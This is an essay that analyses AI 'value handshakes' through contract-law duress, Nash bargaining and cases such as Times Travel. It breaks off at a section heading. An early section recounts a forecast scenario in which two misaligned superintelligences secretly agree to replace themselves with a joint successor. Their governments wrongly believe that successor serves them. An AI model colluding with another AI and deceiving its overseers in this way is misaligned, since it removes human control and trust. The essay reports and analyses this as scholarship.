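# Duress and unconscionability as tests of agreements made under extreme inequality of power

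## Merging two AIs' objectives in proportion to power

Duress and unconscionability are contract law doctrines that let a party escape an agreement. Duress applies when a party agreed because the other side made an illegitimate threat. Unconscionability applies when a party could not protect its own interests and ended up with a grossly unfair bargain. Both are exceptions, and courts routinely hold tenants, employees and borrowers to their contracts even though the landlord, employer or bank could far more easily have walked away. Judges do not normally ask whether the price was fair.

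Inequality alone does not undo a contract. It is harder to say whether an agreement binds when the inequality is extreme and the terms reflect the weaker party's weakness. Philosophers of coercion and exploitation have worked on this question alongside lawyers, and writers on advanced AI have supplied a test case in which power is nearly the only factor. In a "value handshake", rival AIs replace themselves with one successor that pursues a mix of their objectives. In the best-known version, each AI's objectives are weighted in proportion to its chance of winning a war against the other. Neither AI lies or misreads the terms, and both consent. No court has ruled on such an agreement, so contract law can only be applied to it by analogy.

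### The value handshake

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, compared two AIs with two corporations that want to cooperate. Corporations that trade bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts and of missing good deals because each side knows things that the other does not. Merging saves some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm do not do what its owners want. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then handing over all their information and assets to it. Each original AI would only have to check, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed function, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. On this reasoning, a whole society of AIs might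 merge voluntarily until one remained. Dai left open how the parties would set the weights.

The blogger Scott Alexander supplied the name "values handshake" and a rule for the weights. The phrase appears in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, superintelligences that face even odds of annihilation instead adopt "the vector average" of their value systems, and since few value systems are exact opposites, both gain. He returned to the idea in the essay "The Hour I First Believed", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried on 2 April of that year. The glossary entry *Values handshakes* on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, reproduces the passage that later writers have in mind.

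In that passage, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know and agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance. Each then rewrites itself as a jointly designed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. A value handshake like this one, in which each party's share equals its chance of victory, is a power-weighted merger.

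Alexander gives several reasons why both AIs might prefer merging to fighting. The loser of a war disappears. Both sides put resources into weapons that could have gone to paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner may be so damaged that a third party destroys it, and a losing superintelligence might adopt a scorched-earth strategy that ruins the universe for everyone. If both can predict the result, fighting is also unnecessary. He thinks a merger is better than a treaty that partitions the universe, because some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single successor can put each to its best use without trading. It can also present a united front to outsiders.

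The strength of these reasons depends on how much each party values further gains. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that an AI whose utility rises linearly with the number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it. Such an AI settles only because war destroys things or because a merger uses resources better, while an AI with diminishing returns also has a reason to settle because war is a gamble.

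*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives a more recent version. An American and a Chinese superintelligence, neither of which has the goals its makers intended, propose that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replace them both. The two governments believe that Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish, but it actually embodies a compromise between the two AIs, which did not want to have to fight each other. The scenario divides the technology into two problems, the first of which is building a successor that reliably follows an agreed text. This was impossible at the time of writing, but would become easy once developers could align a superintelligence with any written specification, since a treaty is one such specification. The second problem, making sure that both sides go through with the replacement, would remain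 tricky. The proposed safeguard is to make the replacement gradual, so that a side that defects when it is 30% complete has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure along with all of its adversary's.

One weakness of the story is that it does not explain how the two AIs arrive at their shares. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds their cooperation implausible because one is so much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. The imbalance alone does not remove the motive for a deal, because as long as war destroys something, some division leaves both parties better off. But there are usually many such divisions, and the parties still have to pick one.

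### Weights and shares

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the party prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the party ranks its options by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. The obvious way to combine two parties' utility functions U₁ and U₂ is a weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

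Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, trace this recommendation to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. They study an agent that acts for two principals and may randomise between policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. They show that every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which covers much of the same ground, treats the weights as what the principals would bargain over, since they determine how much the machine prioritises each of them.

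It is tempting to read weights of 90-10 as nine tenths of the universe for one party and one tenth for the other. That reading is wrong. Suppose there is one divisible resource of size 1, each party's utility equals the amount it receives, and the first party receives x. The successor then maximises

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x,

which keeps rising until x = 1. The first party gets everything. Weights of 60-40 give 0.4 + 0.2x and the same result, so a thumbtack AI that accepted a 40% weight in such a world would have signed away every thumbtack. With equal weights the sum is 0.5 whatever x is, and the successor has no reason to prefer one division to another.

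Diminishing returns change the split by an amount that depends on the utility functions. If each party's utility is the logarithm of what it receives, the successor sets 0.9/x equal to 0.1/(1 − x), which gives the first party a share of exactly 0.9, the same as its weight. If utility is the square root instead, the same weights give the first party almost 99%. Where there are several resources, as in Alexander's argument about efficient use, and utilities are linear, a successor with 90-10 weights gives a resource to the weak party only if the weak party would get more than nine times as much utility from it as the strong party would. The weights also have no definite meaning until the parties agree on a common scale, because doubling every number in U₂ doubles the second party's contribution to the sum without changing its preferences.

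A power-weighted merger between parties with linear utilities must therefore specify more than the weights. One option is to fix shares of the outcome by instructing the successor to devote 90% of the resource to one objective and 10% to the other. The other is to hold a single lottery over weights, after which the successor serves only the first party, with a probability of 90%, or only the second, with a probability of 10%. Both options give expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the lottery leaves one party with nothing. Critch and Russell also interpret weights as the odds of a coin, but their coin determines which principal's problem the agent is facing, and the agent has to act without seeing the result. It therefore gives the entire resource to the principal with the higher probability, just as it would if it maximized the weighted sum. From here on, "90-10" means shares of the outcome.

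Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are efficient only when the principals agree about the probabilities. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 20 from half of it and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Giving all of it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected utility of 27, based on their own beliefs. No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can match this for both. An efficient robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot then observed, so the better predictor gains influence, much as if the two had made a bet.

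Alexander avoids the complication by assuming that his AIs agree on the odds of victory. A power-weighted merger depends heavily on this assumption because the odds determine each AI's share. If the strong AI estimates its chance of winning at 90% and the weak AI estimates its own at 20%, their claims add up to 110% and no division can satisfy both.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and not based on measurements. Two AIs, one strong and one weak, could obtain a total of 1 by merging. Their utilities are linear and comparable, running from 0 for an AI that gets nothing to 1 for one that gets everything, and the AIs agree on all probabilities.

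If the two coexist in peace, the strong party gets 0.70 and the weak party 0.20. They lose the other 0.10 by guarding against each other and by using resources where they happen to be. If they fight, the war destroys 0.30, and the strong party has a 90% chance of taking the remaining 0.70. Its expected result is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the weak party's is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07. A power-weighted merger gives the strong party 0.90 and the weak party 0.10.

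| | Strong party | Weak party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| War (expected) | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Power-weighted merger | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Nash's solution, if the alternative is coexistence | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Nash's solution, if the alternative is war | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The merger gives each party exactly what it could expect from a war that destroyed nothing. Compared with a destructive war, the strong party gains 0.27 and the weak party gains 0.03. Compared with coexistence, the strong party gains 0.20 and the weak party loses 0.10, half of what it had. The weak party therefore has a reason to accept only if it expects war otherwise, although war would also leave the strong party worse off than coexistence, with 0.63 instead of 0.70. Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether it should be compared with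 war or with coexistence.

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point, or fallback, is what each party gets if there is no agreement. The gain from agreement is the agreed total minus the sum of the fallbacks. This gain is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 if the fallback is coexistence and 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 if it is war.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. If the strong party receives x and the fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, the product is

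(x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂).

Nash showed that only the product rule satisfies four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, and parties in identical positions must get identical results. Changing the units of either party's utility must not change the outcome, so the rule avoids the scale problem that weighted sums have. Finally, removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice.

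When utilities are linear and the parties are dividing a fixed total, the product is largest where the two gains are equal, so each party receives its fallback plus half of the total gain. If the fallback is coexistence, each party gains 0.05, and they end with 0.75 and 0.25. If the fallback is war, each gains 0.15, and they end with 0.78 and 0.22. Power affects this solution only through the fallbacks. A power-weighted merger counts power twice, because the strong party starts with the better fallback and also takes 90% of what the parties save by not fighting. Even with war as the alternative, Nash's solution gives the weak party more than twice what the power-weighted merger does.

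Nash's solution is still not a standard of fairness, because it takes the fallbacks as given, even when one of them is probable destruction. It takes no account of how a party came to have a bad fallback, or whether the other side chose its threats to worsen it. The solution does show that chances of victory do not dictate the terms, even between parties who care only about results. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives a fictional example of a negotiation over space. Two AIs that would probably lose an all-out conflict get 50% and 25% of space, and the AI on the stronger side accepts the remaining 25%. The stronger side settles for so little because it is risk-averse and minds the death and destruction of a war much more than its opponents do. In Nash's terms, its fallback is worse than its military odds suggest. The deal divides resources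 among the three AIs, which all continue to exist, and creates a new AI to enforce the terms. It does not merge their objectives, but the bargaining problem is the same.

### Void, voidable and unenforceable agreements

Lawyers distinguish three ways in which an agreement can fail to bind. A void agreement, such as a contract to commit murder, never had legal effect, so neither party has to cancel it. A voidable contract is valid until the wronged party cancels it. For example, a buyer whom the seller deceived about a car can either keep to the contract or rescind it. Rescission returns both parties to where they stood before the contract, so the buyer returns the car and the seller refunds the price. The buyer can lose this right by confirming the purchase after learning the truth, by waiting too long, or because the parties can no longer return what they exchanged. An unenforceable contract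 is valid, but a court will not order anyone to perform it. A spoken promise to sell land is unenforceable where a statute requires a written contract. If the parties carry out an unenforceable contract anyway, their performance generally stands.

Duress usually makes a contract voidable. Unconscionability may lead a court to set the bargain aside or, in the United States, to strike out the offending clause and enforce the rest. Rescission is a poor remedy for a value handshake because it requires a wronged party who can choose to cancel and an earlier position to which both parties can return. After a completed handshake, the weak AI no longer exists and its assets belong to the successor.

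## Duress in contract law

Duress makes a contract voidable because of how one party obtained the other's agreement. For most of its history the doctrine covered only threats of death, injury or imprisonment. Courts gradually extended it to threats against property and then to economic pressure, which English judges first accepted in the 1970s. The usual modern example is a supplier that threatens to break an existing contract unless the customer pays more than the agreed price.

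The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Lord Burrows, one of the judges, said that a victim of duress must prove that the other party applied illegitimate pressure and that this pressure caused the victim to enter the contract. A victim of economic duress must also prove that it had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

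American law is similar. Its main statement is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 175, a contract is voidable if an improper threat by the other party induced the victim to agree and left the victim no reasonable alternative. Farnsworth (1982), in *Coercion in Contract Law*, counts four requirements because he treats the existence of a threat separately from its impropriety.

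### A threat by the other party

Section 174 of the Restatement covers the rare cases in which someone physically forces another person to sign, for example by seizing their hand and moving the pen. The signer has not agreed to anything, so the contract is void. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* contrasts this with duress by threat, in which the victim does decide to sign and the contract is only voidable.

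Duress requires pressure from a person, normally the other party to the contract. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, illustrate this with *Zuckerman v Metropolitan Museum of Art*. Paul Leffmann, a German Jew who had fled to Italy, sold Picasso's *The Actor* in 1938 to pay for his escape from Fascist rule. A relative later sued the museum, which had come to own the painting. In 2018 a federal trial court in New York held that Leffmann had not sold under duress, because the buyers had not created the danger that made him sell. An appeal court upheld the result in 2019 on the different ground that the family had waited too long to sue.

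Desperation alone does not make a contract voidable. This rule can seem harsh, but without it buyers would avoid desperate sellers, leaving those sellers worse off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer adds that people in dire need have especially good reason to want their consent treated as valid.

Under section 175, the victim of a third party's threat can cancel the contract unless the other contracting party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. For example, a seller who agreed to a sale because of a gangster's threat can cancel it if the buyer knew about the threat.

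### When a threat is improper

Most threats in business are legitimate. A customer may threaten to go elsewhere, and an employee may threaten to resign. Section 176 of the Restatement therefore uses two lists to identify illegitimate threats.

A threat on the first list is improper even if the resulting contract is fair. The list covers threats of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or defamation), threats of criminal prosecution, bad-faith threats of a civil lawsuit, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. It also covers a threat that would itself be a crime or tort if the person making it obtained property as a result.

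The second list, in section 176(2), applies only if the resulting exchange is not on fair terms. Even then, one of three further conditions must hold:

- The threatened act would harm the victim and would not significantly benefit the threatener.
- Earlier unfair dealing by the threatener made the threat significantly more effective.
- The threatener is otherwise using power for illegitimate ends.

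Suppose a landowner threatens to put up a high fence solely to darken his neighbour's windows unless the neighbour buys a strip of land at three times its value. The threat meets the first condition even if the fence is legal, and the price is unfair. A threat to sell the strip to another buyer would not meet the condition, because the landowner would gain from the sale. Section 176(2) thus adds the fairness of the terms to a doctrine that otherwise looks at how a party obtained agreement.

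The legal scholar Elhauge uses a related idea to explain duress in general. On his account, a threat to do something lawful is coercive only if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatener would not have done the thing if it had been unable to threaten it. If a supplier would have closed an unprofitable branch anyway, telling customers so is a warning, and they can only gain from the chance to pay to keep it open. The threat to build the fence is contrived, because nobody would build it except to extract the money. In the worked example of a merger, war leaves even the strong AI worse off than peace, so its threat of war would be contrived unless it had some other reason to fight.

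Seidenfeld and Mungan, in *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, observe that courts have no coherent account of why some threats are wrongful when the threatened act is neither a crime nor a tort. They would treat a threat as wrongful when its motive is rent-seeking, which means capturing existing wealth without creating any. Bayern (2015) replies that courts could not apply this test. Much ordinary bargaining is also about who captures the gain from a deal, so a judge would need a way to distinguish bargaining for a larger share from rent-seeking.

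### Causation

A threat matters only if it had some effect on the victim's decision. The leading case is *Barton v Armstrong*, which the Privy Council decided in 1973 on appeal from New South Wales. Barton was the managing director of an Australian company and Armstrong its former chairman. Barton agreed that the company would pay Armstrong off and that he would buy Armstrong's shares. Armstrong had threatened to have Barton murdered, but Barton also had commercial reasons to want Armstrong out of the company and might have signed without the threats.

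The majority held that it was enough for the threats to be one of Barton's reasons for signing, even if he might well have signed anyway, and that Armstrong had to prove that the threats had contributed nothing. The judges borrowed this rule from the law of fraud, under which a liar cannot keep a bargain by showing that the victim had other reasons for making it.

Judges require a stronger causal link when the pressure is economic. In 1992 Lord Goff said that the pressure must be a "significant cause" of the contract. In a later case Mance J refused to find duress because the pressure had not contributed enough to the agreement. The difference is sensible because some economic pressure, unlike a death threat, is among the ordinary causes of almost every commercial contract.

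In the United States, whether a threat induced a contract depends on its effect on the actual victim. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains that it makes no difference if the victim was unusually timid. The threatener therefore cannot defend the contract by arguing that a braver person would have refused.

### No reasonable alternative

In *Austin Instrument v Loral*, which New York's highest court decided in 1971, Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and had ordered gear parts from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin demanded the order for all the parts it needed, including those for which other suppliers had bid less. Austin also demanded higher prices for parts it had already agreed to supply, and then stopped deliveries. Loral contacted the other manufacturers on its approved list, found that none could deliver in time, and gave in.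 After the last delivery it sued to recover the increase.

Loral won by four votes to three. In theory it could have refused, bought parts late and sued Austin for breach of contract. The majority did not consider this a reasonable alternative, because Loral would have missed its deadlines with the Navy and risked losing that contract and future ones. Bayern points out that Loral used duress to claim restitution of money it had already paid. Duress can therefore support a claim as well as provide a defence for a party that has not yet performed.

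Other American claimants have failed because they had a reasonable alternative to agreeing. Kiener and Patterson list cases in which the claimant could have borrowed from another lender, gone to court, or declined a severance package and sued for unlawful dismissal. The New Zealand case *Dold v Murphy* (2020) illustrates another alternative, doing without the deal. Three men owned a tourism company and received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars for it. Murphy, who held 6.2%, refused to sell unless each of the other two paid him an extra 2 million. They paid, and Dold then sued to recover his payment. The court rejected the claim mainly because Murphy could lawfully refuse to sell. Lord Burrows added that Dold had a reasonable alternative, since he could have kept his shares.

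### The overborne will

Judges used to explain duress by saying that the threat had overborne the victim's will, so the victim had not really consented. Some American decisions still use versions of this theory, describing the victim as deprived of free will.

In 1982 the English legal scholar Patrick Atiyah attacked the theory that duress deprives victims of their will. He argued that a person who hands over money at gunpoint knows what is happening, compares the options and makes a sensible choice. The more terrible the threat, the more firmly the victim wants to comply. Criminal courts had already recognised that someone who commits an offence under duress acts intentionally, and Atiyah saw no reason for contract law to assume otherwise. If duress required the absence of will, hardly any victim would qualify. Atiyah thought the important questions were which threats people may make and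 when a victim who has given in may reopen the matter.

Kiener and Patterson reach the same conclusion with two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In both, a club is in financial trouble and a man called Uncool wants to enter its VIP area. In Boycott, he says he will stop coming to the club unless he is let in. In Slander, he says he will spread false rumours unless he is let in. Either action would cost the club 1,000 dollars in profit, and the owner lets him in both times. The owner faces the same loss, feels the same pressure and has the same alternatives in each case, but most people think the consent is valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander. The difference must therefore lie in what Uncool threatens to do.

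English judges had accepted this view by the early 1980s. In a case about a trade union that had prevented a ship from leaving port, Lord Diplock said that the victim of duress understands the contract and consents to it. The victim can revoke this consent because the law does not regard the pressure behind it as legitimate. This is why duress by threat makes a contract voidable rather than void.

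### Threats to do something lawful

Dougherty's two cases are easy because spreading false rumours is wrong in itself. Suppose instead that Uncool discovers the owner is having an affair and threatens to tell the owner's wife unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. Uncool is allowed to tell her and to ask for entry, but combining the two is blackmail. Wertheimer distinguishes the morality of an action from the morality of a proposal, and blackmail shows that a proposal can be wrong even when the threatened action is permissible.

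Lawyers call duress "lawful act duress" when the threatened act is itself lawful. In English law, the Theft Act 1968 makes a demand with menaces blackmail unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Lord Atkin said of the blackmailer in 1937, "What he has to justify is not the threat, but the demand of money." Judges in lawful act duress cases have therefore concentrated on the demand.

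Using the crime of blackmail to decide whether a lawful threat is illegitimate risks circularity. If the demand amounts to blackmail, the threatener is committing a crime, and the pressure is no longer lawful. Lord Burrows avoids the problem by ignoring the crime when he makes that decision.

English courts were cancelling contracts of this kind long before they recognised economic duress. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The father took on the debt after the bank hinted that it would have the son prosecuted, which could have led to transportation for life. The House of Lords refused to hold the father to it. In a 1937 case, a finance company obtained a guarantee from a family firm by implying to one brother that it might prosecute another for forgery. The first brother feared that the shock would kill their sick father. The judge cancelled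 the guarantee. Judges at the time classified these cases as undue influence, a doctrine of equity, the body of law that the Court of Chancery developed to soften the common law. Judges now treat them as duress.

American courts reach similar results more simply, because the Restatement's first list includes threats of criminal prosecution. In *Shasta Water Co v Croke* (1954), the court refused to enforce a promise to pay that a creditor had obtained by threatening prosecution, and said it made no difference whether the money was owed.

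Commercial cases are more difficult because companies routinely threaten lawful acts when they negotiate, such as refusing to supply another company except at a high price. The legal scholar Peter Birks warned that once lawful threats can count as duress, judges have to decide which pressures society should tolerate. Others have argued that English law should abandon lawful act duress. New South Wales largely did so in 2005, when its Court of Appeal limited duress to unlawful conduct, leaving victims of lawful pressure to rely on undue influence and unconscionable conduct.

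### *Times Travel*

In a case involving Times Travel, a small travel agency in Birmingham, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether lawful act duress exists and how far it reaches. Almost all of the agency's business was selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying directly between the United Kingdom and Pakistan. Agents complained that the airline had failed to pay them commission, and some sued. Under pressure from the airline, Times Travel did not join them.

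On 14 September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract on 31 October and offered a new one. Three days later it cut the agency's ticket allocation from 300 to 60 a fortnight, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The existing contract allowed the airline to do both. One of the agency's two directors had asked to take away a draft of the new contract to read it carefully and get legal advice, but the airline had refused. Times Travel signed the new contract on 24 September, giving up all its claims to unpaid commission.

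Two years later Times Travel sued to rescind the contract and recover the commission. Its largest claim was for about £1.2 million in basic commission. The trial judge found that the airline owed this money but genuinely believed that it did not. The airline had no defence to another claim, for about £57,000 in commission on fuel surcharges, but the judge did not find bad faith there either. He nevertheless allowed rescission. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal.

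Nobody disputed that the pressure had caused the agency to sign, or that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The only issue was whether the pressure was illegitimate. All five judges accepted that lawful act duress exists, that it is rare in commercial dealings, and that commercial self-interest normally justifies a demand. They rejected a test based on a range of factors and one based on a general duty of good faith, because either would make contracts too uncertain.

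Lord Hodge, with whom three other judges agreed, started from the few cases in which English courts had granted relief and found two kinds. In one, the threatener used knowledge of a crime by the victim or the victim's close family to obtain a benefit. In the other, the victim could already bring a legal claim against the threatener, who used reprehensible means to manoeuvre the victim into a weak position and force them to give up the claim.

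He relied on two decisions for the second kind. In *Borrelli v Ting*, the liquidators of a collapsed company needed shareholder approval for a plan to fund their work. Ting, the company's former chairman, controlled enough votes to block it. He withheld information that he had a duty to provide, and used forgery and false evidence to oppose the plan. As a court deadline approached, the liquidators agreed to drop all claims against him in return for his support. In *The Cenk K*, shipowners broke a contract to carry a cargo of scrap metal, promised a replacement ship and full compensation, and waited until the customer had no time to look elsewhere. They then refused to provide the replacement unless the customer gave up its claims. The courts did not hold the liquidators or the customer to their agreements.

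Lord Hodge drew his standard from equity, which had long refused to enforce contracts obtained by unconscionable conduct. He thought the airline had made hard-nosed use of a monopoly but had not used reprehensible means. English law gives no relief for unequal bargaining power alone. On his view, therefore, Times Travel would have lost even if the airline had known it owed the commission.

Lord Burrows proposed a more precise test. When one party demands that another give up a claim, the pressure is illegitimate if the threatener deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith. A demand is in bad faith under this test only if the threatener does not genuinely believe that it has a defence to the claim, and in fact has none. The airline had increased the agency's vulnerability by cutting its supply of tickets, but the agency failed to prove bad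 faith. If it had proved this, Lord Burrows would have let it rescind the contract.

The two tests also lead to different results in a variation on an earlier case, *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*. Gallaher, the only distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered a consignment to the wrong warehouse, and thieves stole it. Gallaher mistakenly believed that its customer still had to pay, and threatened to withdraw credit on future orders. The customer paid £17,000 and failed to get it back. If Gallaher had known that it was owed nothing, Lord Burrows would have ordered repayment, but Lord Hodge would not.

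| Facts | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| *Borrelli v Ting* | Duress | Duress |
| *The Cenk K* | Duress | Duress, assuming the owners knew they had no defence |
| *CTN*, as decided | No duress | No duress |
| *CTN*, if Gallaher had known that it was owed nothing | No duress | Duress |
| *Times Travel*, as decided | No duress | No duress |
| *Times Travel*, if the airline had known that it owed the commission | No duress | Duress |

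Lord Hodge objected to the bad-faith test mainly because it has no clear principle behind it. A monopolist may demand a large sum for a new contract, although it has no prior right to the money. Lord Hodge did not see why demanding that the customer give up a valid claim should be different. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, because companies often settle disputes without knowing who is legally right.

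Lord Burrows answered persuasively that the difference is dishonesty about an existing right. A company that asks for a high price claims no prior right to it, whereas a company that pretends to owe nothing is trying to escape a debt it knows it owes. He also noted that Lord Hodge's words "reprehensible" and "unconscionable" are less certain than his own test, although the majority had chosen them partly for certainty. He objected that Times Travel should not have a weaker claim just because the monopoly had already made it vulnerable. Lord Hodge's approach does give more protection to a strong party that the threatener has tricked into weakness than to one that was weak from the start.

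Lord Burrows insisted, however, that the bad-faith test works only where the parties already have legal rights and duties towards each other, because the judge needs something against which to measure the threatener's honesty. The test cannot identify an excessive price for a new contract. He rejected several wider tests, among them whether a demand goes well beyond what is normal in commerce, whether reasonable and honest people would think the threat a proper way to support the demand, and whether the threat is out of proportion to the threatener's legitimate interest. He feared these tests would leave too much to the individual judge.

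### Later decisions and other countries

The court applied these limits in 2023, in *Law Debenture Trust Corporation v Ukraine*. In December 2013 Ukraine had borrowed 3 billion dollars from Russia by issuing bonds under English law. When it did not repay them, the trustee for the bonds sued. Ukraine replied that Russia had forced it to borrow by restricting trade and threatening to use force. The majority held that the economic pressure was not illegitimate in English law, but that threats of violence against people and property could be, and it allowed that part of Ukraine's defence to go to trial. The case is closer to a value handshake than a dispute about airline tickets is, because Ukraine claimed that a stronger power had threatened it with war. The decision suggests that a court would treat a threat to attack very differently from a threat to stop trading.

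Courts elsewhere in the Commonwealth are also cautious. New Zealand courts recognise lawful act duress but seldom find it, as *Dold v Murphy* shows. Australian courts disagree about whether it exists. In Canada, the New Brunswick Court of Appeal criticised the idea of illegitimate pressure because it is unclear when pressure stops being legitimate, but Ontario's courts still require the pressure to be illegitimate. Lord Hodge expected courts in Canada and the United States to be more open than English courts to claims based on bad-faith demands, because both countries recognise a general duty of good faith in performing contracts.

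### Duress as disqualification

Kiener and Patterson think the English judges lacked a principle to explain when lawful pressure becomes illegitimate. They propose one taken from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German legal philosopher, who held that someone who obtains a promise by certain kinds of wrongdoing becomes unfit to acquire a right from it. On this view, the victim really consents, but the threatener cannot rely on that consent.

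Their argument has five steps. The first is that enforcing a contract involves more than reporting that somebody has a duty. The enforcing party says "you owe this to me", and needs the authority to demand it. Here they follow the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who calls this authority second-personal because one person addresses the demand to another.

They then argue that this authority depends on how a party obtained the other's consent. People can hold each other accountable only if they recognise each other as agents who make their own decisions. Someone who coerces another person into a promise and then demands that they keep it is holding the victim accountable after refusing to respect the victim's choices.

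In the third step, a party that applies improper pressure therefore loses the authority to enforce the promise. In the fourth step, the victim may either cancel the contract or waive the disqualification. Waiving it restores the threatener's authority, much as forgiveness can restore a relationship. A victim who had an adequate legal remedy at the time and did not use it loses the right to cancel.

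Finally, they hold that what counts as proper conduct and adequate self-help depends on the parties' relationship. Commercial parties may bargain hard, and courts expect them to use lawyers. A trustee can disqualify itself by applying even mild pressure to a beneficiary, who should not have to sue to be safe. Employees and consumers get more protection than commercial parties, although an executive with a lawyer has to do more to protect herself than an hourly worker.

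Kiener and Patterson also criticise the rule that the victim must have had no reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part in stock but demands five times the usual price. Paying would cripple the manufacturer, but so would missing the deadline. Since the two options are about equally bad, refusing would be a reasonable alternative, yet Kiener and Patterson regard the supplier's conduct as plainly coercive.

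To explain this they use two measures from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. If complying with a demand costs the victim *c* and refusing costs *r*, then

coercive pressure = *r* − *c*, and coercive burden = *r* + *c*.

A mugger who demands a wallet worth 1 and threatens a harm worth 100 creates a pressure of 99 and a burden of 101. If the supplier's price costs the manufacturer 90 and a missed deadline costs 100, the pressure is only 10 but the burden is 190. The merger example has the same structure as the supplier case. Compared with peaceful coexistence, the weak AI loses 0.10 in a merger and 0.13 in a war. The pressure is only 0.03, but the burden is 0.23, more than the 0.20 the weak AI had to begin with.

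Feinberg's measures capture how hard a threat presses on the victim, but not whether the threat is legitimate. Boycott and Slander, for example, have exactly the same pressure and burden. The burden also adds together two losses, though the victim will suffer only one of them. Courts also may not need the correction. In *Austin*, Loral could have refused and accepted the consequences, and perhaps some managers would have done so. The majority still found that Loral had no reasonable alternative, because it considered whether the other options would have protected the company, not whether choosing them would have been irrational. Kiener and Patterson concede that it is unclear how far courts hold the view they criticise.

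Their larger theory explains well why a contract made under duress is voidable, why only the victim can cancel it, and why desperate circumstances that the other party did not cause do not establish duress. It also explains how a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. For example, a creditor may have every right to report a crime but no authority to acquire a contractual right by threatening to report it.

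Kiener and Patterson's account is much less successful at identifying which threats are illegitimate. They say that a party must not treat the other as someone whose vulnerabilities it can exploit. Taken literally, this would condemn Murphy, who held out for an extra $4 million, and any monopolist that charges a high price. They avoid this result by allowing hard bargaining between commercial parties. But then legitimacy depends on the norms of the relationship. A judge has to know which kinds of pressure those norms permit before deciding that anyone is disqualified, and Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows disagreed about which kinds they permit.

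Kiener and Patterson call the supplier in their example coercive, but they do not say that it had already agreed to sell the part. In their discussion of *Austin*, they say that a supplier may legitimately demand a higher price when the parties are first making a contract, and loses this power only once the buyer is locked in. By that reasoning, the supplier in their own example has done nothing wrong. They also say that a commercial party disqualifies itself if it manufactures distress in order to exploit it, for instance by withholding money it owes. The airline in *Times Travel* seems to be disqualified, because it withheld commission and cut the agency's ticket allocation, but it honestly believed that it owed nothing. Their theory does not settle whether that belief prevents disqualification.

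Their partial reply is that the norms come from the purpose of each relationship. Commercial exchange, for example, exists to create wealth through voluntary deals, and manufacturing distress defeats that purpose. This gives judges some guidance in familiar relationships, where people broadly agree on the purpose. It gives very little when two parties meet for the first time with no shared market, profession or legal system, because they have no established relationship to take the norms from.

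## How to tell a threat from an offer

Lord Burrows could test whether a demand was honest only where the parties already had legal rights against each other. Philosophers have looked for a distinction that works without a contract or a court. Most start from the idea that threats coerce people and offers do not. On the standard view, a threat makes recipients worse off than some baseline if they refuse, and an offer makes them better off than that baseline if they accept, but choosing the baseline is hard.

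### Comparing a proposal with a baseline

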